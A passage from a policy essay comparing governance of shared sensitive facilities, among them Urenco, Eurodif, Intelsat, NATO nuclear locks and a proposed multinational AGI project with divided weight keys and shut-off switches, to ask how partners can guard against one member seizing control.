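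A customer's contract can also create a military link. Die Linke (2017), Germany's Left party, submitted a parliamentary question about press reports that Urenco had agreed to supply enriched uranium for four Tennessee Valley Authority reactors. Those reactors were to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the force of nuclear warheads. Almelo's ban covers weapon-grade uranium for bombs. Power reactors use much less enriched uranium, and tritium is not uranium, so the ban doesn't obviously cover such a contract, even though the fuel would help to maintain an arsenal.

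### The British request

British nuclear submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. Britain stopped making it in 1962 and has relied on the United States since, but the United States stopped in 1992 and now draws on old stock. The UK Government's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), a statement to Parliament that November, announced that ministers were exploring ways to produce reactor fuel for defence at home. The International Panel on Fissile Materials links this plan to doubts about future American deliveries. Ministers promised to respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Britain's voluntary halt, in force since 1995, on making uranium and plutonium for weapons. The halt does not cover submarine fuel, but the same uranium could be used in a bomb, so other countries would need some proof that it was not.

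On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to support the plan. The company told the German newspaper taz (*Deutscher Urananreicherer*) that the request concerned its Capenhurst site. It said the government had imposed the requirement and Urenco had not started the initiative.

Accounts differ on what the help would involve. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought a separate British plant with ETC centrifuges was the most practical option. In November, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte*, the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Urenco itself would produce the uranium. Making military fuel in Urenco's own plant would put the shared facility to military use, while a separate plant would use only the shared technology.

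On the day of the announcement, the Dutch foreign minister told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026) that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence. He wrote that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that its involvement was compatible with international law. The cabinet believed the British plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies.

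The treaty's wording supports Berendsen's claim that Britain kept its freedom to use the technology, although the International Panel on Fissile Materials could not tell whether anyone had written down such a reservation in 1970. Berendsen's other claim, that Urenco must help, fits less well with the panel's reading. The Treaty of Cardiff guarantees that members will receive centrifuges, but the panel concluded that this guarantee would not cover a British military plant. The panel also thought that the Netherlands, Germany or France could instruct its representatives at ETC to vote against supplying such a plant. If so, the Dutch government had a choice about helping, although it described this as an obligation.

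Germany gave a narrower answer in July, when Rita Schwarzelühr-Sutter, a state secretary at the environment ministry, told Die Linke that the plans were in line with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Almelo, according to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*. She added that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany. But neither she nor Urenco would tell taz whether the company's research arm in the German town of Gronau would provide services or knowledge, which left open the possibility that German engineers would improve the machines used to enrich the uranium in England.

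Mareike Hermeier, Die Linke's spokeswoman on nuclear safety, argued that Germany could have stopped the plan because the Treaty of Almelo requires unanimity. However, a unanimity rule gives a member a veto only over decisions that the committee has to take. If Britain needs no permission to build its own plant, the committee has nothing to vote on, and the companies would then decide whether to supply the centrifuges. The German government had already told parliament in March, in *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (Bundesregierung, 2026), that it monitored Urenco for the spread of weapons under the treaties and left business decisions to the company.

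### Capture or a right reserved from the start

Whether the British request amounts to capture depends on the purpose all three governments agreed to in 1970. Critics can point to the treaty's first article, which describes commercial use. The International Panel on Fissile Materials wrote that running a Urenco plant for military purposes would conflict with the company's founding principles. Critics also object that Dutch and German engineers, whose countries have no nuclear weapons, helped develop technology that would now serve a nuclear-armed navy. Laka, a Dutch foundation critical of nuclear power, accused Berendsen of abandoning the principle of strict separation between civil and military nuclear work, according to junge Welt's *Den Haag hängt mit drin*. Laka feared that Capenhurst could enrich uranium to any level the British defence ministry wanted, without outside control.

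In Britain's favour, the treaty bans bomb material in the joint companies and weapon use by the two members without nuclear weapons, but not all military use. The drafters could have written a broader ban if the three governments had wanted one. Berendsen's account of a reserved right is consistent with this. The Dutch have also approved the request and Germany has called it lawful, so Britain is not acting against its partners' wishes.

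The British case is stronger, at least for a separate plant, which would leave Urenco's own plants doing civil work. Producing submarine fuel inside Urenco's plant would be harder to justify, because it would stretch a purpose described as commercial, and the partners' consent would matter a great deal. A record from 1970 showing that Dutch and German ministers accepted the reservation would largely settle the argument. Without one, the best evidence is that the partners have not tried to stop Britain since June.

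Britain's advantage came from being the only founder with nuclear weapons, not from extra shares or votes. This status exempted it from restrictions that bound the other two founders. Future partners in any joint facility could look for the same problem by checking which members each ban in the draft treaty would leave unrestricted.

### Germany's plan to buy a third

Deutschlandfunk's *Militärische Bedeutung* (2026) reported on 13 November 2026 that the German government planned to buy the third of Urenco held by RWE and E.ON. The day before, an unexplained item of 4 billion euros for shares in energy companies had appeared in Germany's draft budget. The economics ministry declined to comment. Three people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the German government wanted more influence over Europe's nuclear deterrent. One of them said that the British and Dutch governments had already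 discussed the purchase with Germany, and that it would probably not be final before mid-2027 (Reuters, *L'Allemagne envisagerait de racheter les participations de RWE et d'E.ON*).

The companies had their own reasons to sell. Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, so a fuel supplier is of little strategic use to them. Urenco's growing military work had also caused unease at both firms, according to a Die Welt report cited in dpa-AFX's *Aktien von E.ON und RWE im Fokus*. But E.ON's chief executive had said his company could consider a sale only with the government's consent, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg*.

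The German government takes part in the treaty committees but owns no shares, and the most usable veto over a British plant is through company votes. In theory, the purchase would let the government cast those votes itself. It would also make it harder for the government to describe military work as someone else's business decision.

The reported motives suggest that Berlin would use the votes to help Britain. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan* reports that government sources told the newspaper Handelsblatt that Berlin had acted at Britain's request, and that American interest in a stake had hurried the decision. If these unnamed sources are right, one shareholder that supports military work would replace two that were uneasy about it. This would increase public ownership of Urenco and reduce internal opposition without breaking any rules. An American shareholder would have created a different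 problem, because the United States has its own plans to produce military uranium.

### When one member has the technology

France controlled Eurodif mainly because no other member could run the plant. Iran's experience shows how little a stake can be worth when one member has such control. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant and acquired a right to 10 percent of its output. Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which gave it an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif. French interests owned the other 60 percent, so they could outvote Iran before a question reached Eurodif's board.

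After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its reactor orders and stopped its payments. It later asked for enriched uranium, and France refused. They argued over the loan until 1991, when they reached a settlement that brought France's total repayment to roughly 1.6 billion dollars. Iran kept its indirect stake but never obtained fuel.

French ministers could reasonably answer that Iran had abandoned the contract first and had no finished power station that could use the fuel. Eurodif is therefore a doubtful example of capture, but a much better one of what happens in a dispute. France had the plant, the technology and Iran's money, and Iran had to pursue its claim for more than a decade. Iranian officials have often cited the affair as a reason to enrich uranium at home, so France's refusal may have helped create the problem that later consortium proposals were meant to solve.

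The International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk took the same division of roles further. Russia founded it with Kazakhstan in 2007, and Armenia and Ukraine joined later. Those three members hold 10 percent each, and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, holds the other 70, enough to carry any decision that needs two-thirds of the shares. The other members receive a guaranteed supply of enrichment services but have no access to the centrifuges, so they could not run the plant even if they outvoted Rosatom.

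This design suits its stated purpose quite well, because members never see the centrifuges and so can't copy them. Its weakness is that a member's fuel supply depends on good relations with Russia. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and seized Europe's largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia, which Rosatom then helped to run. Ukraine has since turned to the American company Westinghouse for reactor fuel. Ukraine's 10% stake in Angarsk gave it no way to resist the majority partner, and is now close to worthless as a source of supply.

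The other two members are better placed, mostly for reasons unrelated to their votes. Armenia's only nuclear power station is a Soviet design that runs on Russian fuel, so Armenia would depend on Russia with or without a stake. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country and can sell it elsewhere. In 2025 it chose Rosatom to lead the building of its first large nuclear power station.

Russia also keeps 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. The IAEA decides who should receive it, but the uranium is on Russian soil and Russia has to ship it. The IAEA later created a second reserve, which it owns, in Kazakhstan. A country in a dispute with Russia would have more reason to trust the IAEA's reserve.

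### How America lost its majority in Intelsat

Intelsat, the first international organisation for communications satellites, is an encouraging case because its strongest member gave up much of its control. It began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The American company Comsat started with a 61 percent share. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the agreement kept Comsat's from falling below 50.6 percent. Comsat also managed the system, and American firms built most of the early satellites.

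Comsat held 61 percent of the votes but could not make the most important decisions alone. For those decisions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat needed partners holding at least that much. It could still block any decision, because the other members held only 39 percent between them.

The interim agreement required the members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreement tied investment shares to each country's use of the satellites and limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes on the governing board. Comsat lost its role as manager by the end of the 1970s. As other countries made more calls by satellite, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

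As other countries used Intelsat's network more, they gained a claim to more votes, and the United States stood to gain from their traffic and money. But the United States kept its advantage in launching satellites for longer than its advantage in votes. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch Symphonie, their communications satellite. The United States agreed only on condition that they did not use it commercially, which might have put it in competition with Intelsat. Western Europe responded by building the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979 and gave the Europeans more freedom than better voting rules could have.

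### An American majority in a joint AGI project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat. It would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because advanced chip production depends on their companies. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

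The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that respect the limits on training. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries would get votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

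MacAskill chose an American majority because he thought the United States would otherwise refuse to join. He thinks the most likely alternative is American control without partners. He therefore let the United States win ordinary votes but tried to constrain it on major decisions, such as choosing the company that develops the AI, setting limits on the AI's values and deciding when to deploy a model. In his summary, these major decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

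The founders' test constrains the United States. Two-thirds of nine is six, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners. Its four Five Eyes partners would not be enough, so it would also have to win over at least one of the chip-making countries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). If those four stayed together, they could block any major decision.

However, the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits the founders' test. It requires only two-thirds of the "vote share", so it matters which equity carries votes. Equity bought by companies has none, and the equity of non-member countries in good standing probably has none either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If v points of equity carry no votes and drop out of the total, the American share of the vote is 52/(100 − v), which reaches two-thirds when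 v is 22.

| How the shares count | American share of the total | What the United States needs to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All the equity has votes | 52.0% | 14.7 more points |
| The 10 points for countries in good standing drop out | 57.8% | 8 more points |
| The 23 points for outside buyers drop out | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Both blocks drop out | 77.6% | Nothing |
| Neither block can vote, but both stay in the total | 52.0% | Almost all of the other founders' 15 points |

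If companies bought all 23 points and these dropped out of the vote count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes and could pass every major decision alone. If the 10 points for countries in good standing also dropped out, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 for the United States to have this power. Because outside buyers would join in stages, the founders might hold all the voting equity at first. The United States would then have 52 of 67 votes when the project chose its first developer.

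The partners gain just as much from the opposite reading. If voteless shares stay in the total, and neither block can vote, the nine founders have 67 points and need 66.7 to pass a major decision, so any partner with more than a third of a point could block one. If the eight partners split their 15 points equally, each would get about 1.9, enough for a veto. If they split them by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get only about 0.2 and would be the one partner without a veto. It would also fall short of the 1 percent of investment that the summary requires for a seat on the board.

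"Vote share" more naturally means a share of the votes that exist, so the reading that favours the United States is probably right. Even if all the equity had votes, dropping the founders' test would badly weaken the partners. The United States could then pass a major decision against all eight other founders by adding 14.7 points from countries outside the founding group. If shares without votes are excluded, it could amend the treaty alone, and so rewrite the purpose by which anyone would judge its conduct.

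MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, so the missing test may be an oversight, and it would be simple to restore. The founders could also add a limit like Intelsat's 40 percent, which would stop the United States from winning ordinary votes alone, though MacAskill's argument about what the United States would accept counts against it.

| Decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
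|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major, under the summary's two tests | The United States, at least five other founders, and enough votes | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| Major, under the draft treaty if 22 or more voteless points drop out | The United States alone | The United States alone |

Restoring the founders' test would leave the American veto in place, and the list of major decisions makes that veto unusually valuable. The list includes enforcing the project's agreements, so if the United States trained a forbidden model in secret, the other members could not enforce the rules against it without American consent. The list also includes choosing the developer, so once an American company had the contract, the United States could probably prevent its replacement. A better rule would bar a member accused of a breach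 from voting on its own case.

The draft's list omits some important choices. It includes deploying a model but not starting a training run, although a two-thirds vote would set the general safety policy. The draft also leaves unclear whether using a new model inside the project counts as deployment. If internal use doesn't count, the United States could decide by ordinary majority to use an unreleased model to help design the next one.

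The partners would have some protection outside the voting rules. The proposal would give every founder access to shut-off switches and, if technically feasible, part of the encrypted weights. The chip-making countries would also have leverage because the United States needs what they supply. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold equipment to get better terms. He also proposes that the partners form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, which makes sense because four of them together could block major decisions. But the benefits he offers the United States include guaranteed supplies of chips. If the partners promised those without conditions, they would give up their best leverage when they joined.

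Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft treaty is meant to be temporary, and the members would replace it within five years of building AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the other countries' use of the system was growing and the strongest member still wanted their business. But the members of an AGI project might renegotiate after the United States had gained access to a system that could do nearly all the work it had needed partners for. The eight other founders would do better to set a date for renegotiation that falls before AGI is built, or to write the later reduction in American votes into the first treaty.

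## Locks, shared keys and shut-off switches

Voting rules work only if members obey them. In case the strongest member or the host seizes the facility, the other members need a way to make it unusable, such as a coded lock, a divided key or a shut-off switch. Most of the experience with such measures comes from American nuclear weapons stored in allied countries.

### Coded locks on American weapons

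By 1960 allied air forces in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) kept aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs. American law required the United States to keep custody of the bombs until war broke out. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO sites late in 1960 and recommended electronic locks. The committee considered American custody "fictional" and believed the allies in fact shared possession, according to a government document published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons until there were plans for locks, according to another of the archive's pages.

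In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the last:

1. stopping one deranged person from using a weapon
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. stopping American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle
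4. making sure that a weapon would not work for a group or foreign government that had seized it

Under the plan, bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get locks that needed a numerical code. Some other weapons needed a separate plug to arm them, and troops would keep the plugs in safes that destroyed their contents if someone broke in. Wiesner thought this equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would certainly deter unauthorised use by troops. It would not fully achieve the fourth aim, the one that matters for capture, because that required a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet.

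The locks gave power to whoever held the codes, and Wiesner pointed out that this could be any level of command. If the American officer at the site held the code, the weapon would be as ready to use as before, but a captor would need only that officer's cooperation. A distant headquarters could hold it instead, but then a unit that lost contact could not fire. The Joint Committee, which had asked for the locks, later worried about putting them on every type of weapon before anyone had experience using them.

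The locks gave host countries no say in whether the United States used nuclear weapons based on their territory. The Italian government had asked for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon in Italy, but an American code could only stop Italy from using one.

### The Multilateral Force

The United States also proposed a nuclear fleet that no NATO member could use alone. Kustnetsov (2004), in *The Multilateral Force debates*, traces the idea to December 1960, when the US Secretary of State offered NATO five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles. By March 1963 the plan was for about 200 missiles on 25 or more surface ships, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*. Crews from several countries would serve under a NATO flag, in a NATO uniform.

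The force's main purpose was political, since the United States would still have 95 percent of NATO's nuclear weapons. Europeans doubted that Washington would risk nuclear war for them, and some officials feared that West Germany would build its own bomb, as Britain and France had. A share in the fleet was supposed to reassure the Germans without giving them weapons of their own.

A mixed crew makes it harder for one government to take a ship, because that government cannot simply order the crew to sail home. This works as long as the crew stays mixed and no nationality can run the ship alone. In July 1963, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* (Bundy, 1963) asked for a study of an experimental ship. The destroyer USS Biddle then sailed until December 1965 with about half its crew from Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Italy and Greece. Kustnetsov reports that they worked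 well together.

The trial could not settle who would be allowed to fire. Kennedy's guidelines suggested a committee that could fire only by unanimous vote, which would have given every member a veto. West German officials worried that other European countries could then block the use of the weapons to defend German territory.

The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) records an argument between American and British ministers in Washington on 7 December 1964 over control of a proposed multinational nuclear fleet. The British Foreign Secretary, Patrick Gordon Walker, argued that equality with the Germans depended on control and had little to do with who manned the ships. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, insisted that the United States could not join a force in which it had no veto. The British wanted this stated publicly because they suspected that some Germans saw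 the fleet as a step towards a European force without an American veto. Gordon Walker also doubted that a veto was enough protection for Britain, since one nation could hold out against the others only up to a point.

McNamara also warned that having foreigners in the crews would make it difficult to hide the United States' redesign of its Minuteman land-based missile from the Soviet Union. Mixed crews therefore risk leaking secrets, as did the shared enrichment work from which Khan stole designs.

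France did most to stop the plan. In late 1964 it warned that German participation would be an unfriendly act, and threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market. It was also pressing the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, over grain prices. Britain was reluctant, and few other allies were keen. That December, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing for an agreement, though he still insisted that any firing require American consent.

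The Soviet Union also objected, because it feared anything that brought West Germany closer to a bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 Washington and Moscow worked out an understanding on nuclear sharing while negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA. The allies settled for consultation, and in December 1966 NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, where members without nuclear weapons could discuss how the alliance would use them, as the US State Department's Office of the Historian recounts. The group gave West Germany some influence over plans, but no physical means of stopping a launch.

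### The coup attempt in Turkey

In July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports that about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs were at Incirlik, a Turkish air base that American forces also used. A Turkish tanker plane from Incirlik refuelled the F-16s that bombed the parliament. The Turkish base commander then walked across the tarmac and asked the Americans for asylum (*Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey*, 2016). They refused, and the Turkish authorities arrested him.

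The Turkish government sealed Incirlik air base for several hours, stopped all flights and cut off electricity. The base ran on backup generators until the following Friday, according to WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017). Mark Fitzpatrick, an analyst quoted by the Belfer Center, said Turkey's labour minister accused the United States of complicity in the coup.

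None of these accounts describes an attempt to get at the bombs, so the episode did not test the locks. According to Woolf, American troops guarded a fenced area with underground vaults, and the bombs were heavy, 12 feet long and reportedly had coded locks. Most experts considered the bombs secure. But these measures were designed to delay intruders while security forces regained control, and some people speculated that a determined group with inside help could get past the locks.

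The delay is useful only if help can arrive. The Americans could expect the Turkish government to help them against a few rebels. If that government had wanted the bombs, reinforcements would have had to enter Turkey against its will, through airspace it had just shown it could close. It could also have stopped the Americans from flying the bombs out. Woolf noted that even with Turkish consent, moving them to another NATO country would require that country's approval.

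### Sealed centrifuges

The black boxes in Thomson and Forden's plan for Iran would hide how the centrifuges work, but a sealed centrifuge still enriches uranium. The seal helps most during normal operation, when foreign staff would notice if someone opened a machine. If the host seized the plant, it could open the machines whenever it liked, so partners who wanted to protect the design, or stop production at once, would have to destroy them.

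Remote destruction is physically plausible because a centrifuge's rotor spins so fast that it can break apart at the wrong speed. In 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of them. Iran's production recovered within months, partly because it could make its own centrifuges. A host that depended on foreign machines would probably take much longer to recover, provided the destruct command reached nearly all of them.

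A partner with such a command would also have a new way to threaten the host. It could irreparably damage a plant worth billions of dollars over a price dispute or a false alarm. A hostile government that stole the command could do the same. After its experience with Eurodif, Iran would have had good reason to refuse a plant that one foreign supplier could wreck. A host might accept the arrangement more readily if several partners had to agree before anyone could send the command.

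### How a threshold key works

A threshold key is a cryptographic key divided among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to make one.

Suppose three people are to share a secret number, 7, so that any two of them can recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can put their points together, draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing at all.)

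The designer requires six holders by using a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Nine holders get one point each, and any six of them, but no fewer, can recover the key. If k of n holders must agree, any n − k + 1 can block use by refusing, so in this case any four can.

Any six of the nine holders can use the key without the consent of the other three, and there are 84 such groups. But any two of these groups have at least three members in common. If the key needed only four holders, two rival groups with no common member could each use it.

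Requiring more holders to agree before a shared key can be used makes misuse harder and paralysis more likely. In an invented example, suppose nine holders act independently. Each has a 20 percent chance of joining an attempt at misuse and, separately, a 20 percent chance of refusing or being unable to help when the group ought to use the key.

| Holders needed | Holders who can block | Chance that misuse succeeds | Chance that proper use fails |
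|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 | 1 | about 1 in 2 million | 87% |

The last row shows the unanimous vote that Kennedy suggested for the Multilateral Force. It is very safe against misuse, but a fleet that could fire only 13 percent of the time might not deter anyone. The right number of required votes depends on whether misuse or failure to act is worse. A high number makes sense for a key that releases a dangerous model, since delay may be tolerable and misuse catastrophic, but the number should be low for a key that stops a model already doing harm.

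Real holders are not independent, so a thief who got one government's part of the key might also get its allies' parts. Holders can also lose their parts. If six of nine parts are needed, the key can't be recovered once four are lost and nobody has a backup.

### Dividing the weights

In a Forethought note, MacAskill proposes a joint AGI project that would encrypt its model weights and distribute parts to its nine founders. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This is meant to protect the other partners if the United States took over the data centres after the project had built AGI. American soldiers could then hold the buildings and the encrypted files, but they could not run the model without the help of five other governments.

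Giving each founder one part of the key would also change the balance of power between the members. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity but only one of the nine parts, so any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights against its wishes. They might also be able to run the model, since half the project's computers would be outside the United States. McNamara refused to join a nuclear force on such terms, and a later American government would probably object too.

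The project could solve this with two keys. The United States would hold one, and the other eight founders would share the second, with five of them needed to use it. Decrypting the weights would still take six governments, always including the United States. The partners would give up little protection against an American takeover, since the United States could not run the model with its key alone. But they would no longer be protected if the United States denied them a model they had helped to pay for, much as France denied fuel to Iran.

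A government that seizes the computers without the key can still use them to train its own model, so dividing the key delays it by roughly the time that training would take. If the government already has the weights in usable form, there is no delay, and it gains both the model and the computers at once.

Locks on model weights also have to hold longer than locks on bombs. The locks at Incirlik only had to hold until troops recovered the bombs. Troops cannot recover every copy of a stolen file, so the encryption has to hold until the model is too old to be dangerous. Good encryption can probably do this as long as the key stays divided.

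### Weights in use

Encryption protects weights much better in storage than in use. To produce an answer, chips multiply the user's text, converted to numbers, by the weights, and they need the weights in decrypted form to do this. Founders can avoid assembling the whole key in one place by having each holder do part of the decryption, but this still leaves a usable set of weights on a machine in some country's territory.

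The founders' agreement therefore controls when the model starts, but it doesn't automatically control what happens afterwards. A model used only occasionally could stay locked most of the time, but one that serves millions of people is unlocked almost continuously, and the host government has physical access to it throughout. Running the model in Japan instead of the United States would only change which government had that access.

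The founders could make the permission expire, so that the machines stopped unless six founders renewed it every week. Whoever seized the machines would then have to obtain new approvals, rather than the partners having to act to stop them. Expiry would also increase the danger of paralysis. If each founder missed 20 percent of renewals, the machines would almost certainly stop at least once a year. If each missed only 2 percent, the yearly chance of a stop would be about one in a thousand. Expiring permission could therefore work well among governments that get on, but badly if they use each renewal to bargain.

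### A switch for every founder

In his summary, MacAskill gives all nine founders divided weights and shut-off switches. His draft treaty includes neither, so the founders would have to add both.

A switch can stop a host from running the model at that site, but not from using weights it has already copied. The switch also works only until the host restores the service. Cutting the electricity would be a weak measure because a host with generators could keep the site running, as Incirlik kept operating for about a week without mains power. A more durable switch would have to be built into the computers.

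If any one leader can press the switch, it is very hard for the United States to keep a captured model running, because any of eight partners can shut it down. But a mistake can also easily stop the project. Suppose each founder has a 2 percent chance every year of causing a wrongful shutdown through error, pressure or a stolen password. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is then about 17 percent a year. It falls to 1.3 percent if two founders must act together, and to 0.06 percent if three must. These figures assume that the founders' failures are independent. Requiring two or three founders seems better than requiring one, since several partners would have reason to act in a real takeover.

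The countries holding shut-off switches might be afraid to use them, because a government that had just seized the most capable AI in the world could threaten whoever pressed first. France's pressure on Erhard shows that an ally can also use unrelated issues, such as grain prices, to change a partner's mind. The United States has more ways to apply such pressure than France had, including tariffs and the troops it stations in several of the founding countries.

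The switch also allows blackmail in the other direction. New Zealand's switch would be as powerful as the American one, so a small founder could threaten to use it unless it got a larger share of the profits. An outside government that wanted to stop the project would need to bribe, threaten or hack only the weakest founder, or the weakest two or three if the rules required more than one to agree to a shutdown. The threat would grow as hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on the model. Partners would then suffer from a shutdown too, so they might hesitate to press the switch even when they should.

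### The hardware in 2025 and 2026

Several of these ideas need computers that enforce their permissions even against whoever has possession of them. Since its H100 generation, Nvidia has sold chips that can keep data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor. This helps customers who rent computers from a company they do not trust, but it is less reassuring when a government controls the building. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections in current Intel and AMD processors, and use this to undermine Nvidia's as well. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these protections to withstand physical attacks.

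Computers can also calculate on data without decrypting it, which would protect a model's weights while it runs. This is still far too slow to be practical for large models.

Building shut-off switches into chips is partly a political problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden controls in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied having any, and argued in August that built-in switches would help hackers and hostile governments. That objection carries some weight for a joint project, because one flaw in the switch could disable every site at once. A switch that needed several founders' keys would be harder to abuse, but the chip would still have to check those keys correctly.

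Hastings-Woodhouse recommended in September 2025 that a government AGI project explore controls built into chips, which suggests that the project could not simply buy such controls. In January 2026 MacAskill proposed dividing the weights only if this was technically feasible. The nearest thing to a commercial product was software that Nvidia said in December 2025 it had developed, which could help show which country a chip was in. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it would not stop the chip from working.

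## Joint control and the concentration of power

Divided keys and shut-off switches protect the governments in a joint project from one another, but they do less to protect countries outside it or the members' own citizens. Merging several developers also concentrates power, meaning that fewer independent actors can check whoever holds a capability. Supporters of a joint project reply that its member governments would check each other, which would replace at least some of the checks lost in the merger.

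Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought, guessed that a single Western AGI project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stressed that they were very unsure. Their guess also depends on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could agree with them about power and still want a single project, if it made such a catastrophe much less likely.

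### What a merger removes

After a merger, the experts who now look for faults in rival companies' models would all work for the same project, which would also have all the chips and money. But rivals are already an imperfect check, because they gain only from exposing faults they don't share. If every company had quietly agreed to help a government spy on its users, none would gain by admitting it. University researchers and independent testers could do some of the checking that rivals do now, but they would need access to the models, and the project would decide who got it unless the law did.

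Hadshar and Davidson also expected a merger to leave the rest of the world with worse AI. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell better models sooner and more cheaply, whereas a single project could keep its best model for itself. However, even with competition, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, one of the most powerful models of 2026, to a small group of American technology firms that April. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*. Anthropic held it back because attackers could have used it too. The Bank of England pressed for access and said British banks would start to get it within days. Competition therefore seems to spread ordinary AI services well, but it doesn't guarantee access to the dangerous capabilities that matter most for power.

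A merger would also bring the project closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain the state's resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to resist the other.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports this part of the argument. Early in 2026, after the two disagreed about safeguards on Anthropic's AI, the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. The director of a government laboratory could hardly have done that, because the officials making the demand would have been the director's superiors. But the government could still punish an independent company severely, and it could also have turned to a more willing competitor. Nolan reported that even during the court case, the White House was preparing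 to let federal departments, including Defense, use Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic's independence let it object but did not prevent the government from getting access to its technology.

### Rules that a government can reverse

A single project could have rules that limit its power. Hadshar and Davidson suggested letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The rules could also forbid the project from buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. But they thought such rules would be easier to reverse than competition. A company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive, while a monopoly with a good charter is constrained only by that charter.

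Britain's veto over American use of the atomic bomb is an example of a check that depended on policy. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent for Japan in July 1945. A year later Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American atomic secrets, even though British scientists had helped build the bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto in return for limited technical cooperation.

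The promised veto had lasted less than five years. Britain then built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs again. A separate programme gave Britain influence that the United States could not remove by changing its own law, but it also added another nuclear power.

Competition depends on policy too, because governments approve mergers and enforce the laws against monopolies. A government determined to ignore a project's charter could also force companies to merge. But a forced merger of five companies would be public and meet resistance from their investors and staff, whereas officials can ignore a charter quietly. The merger would also be harder to undo, since a new rival would need years to gather chips and experienced people.

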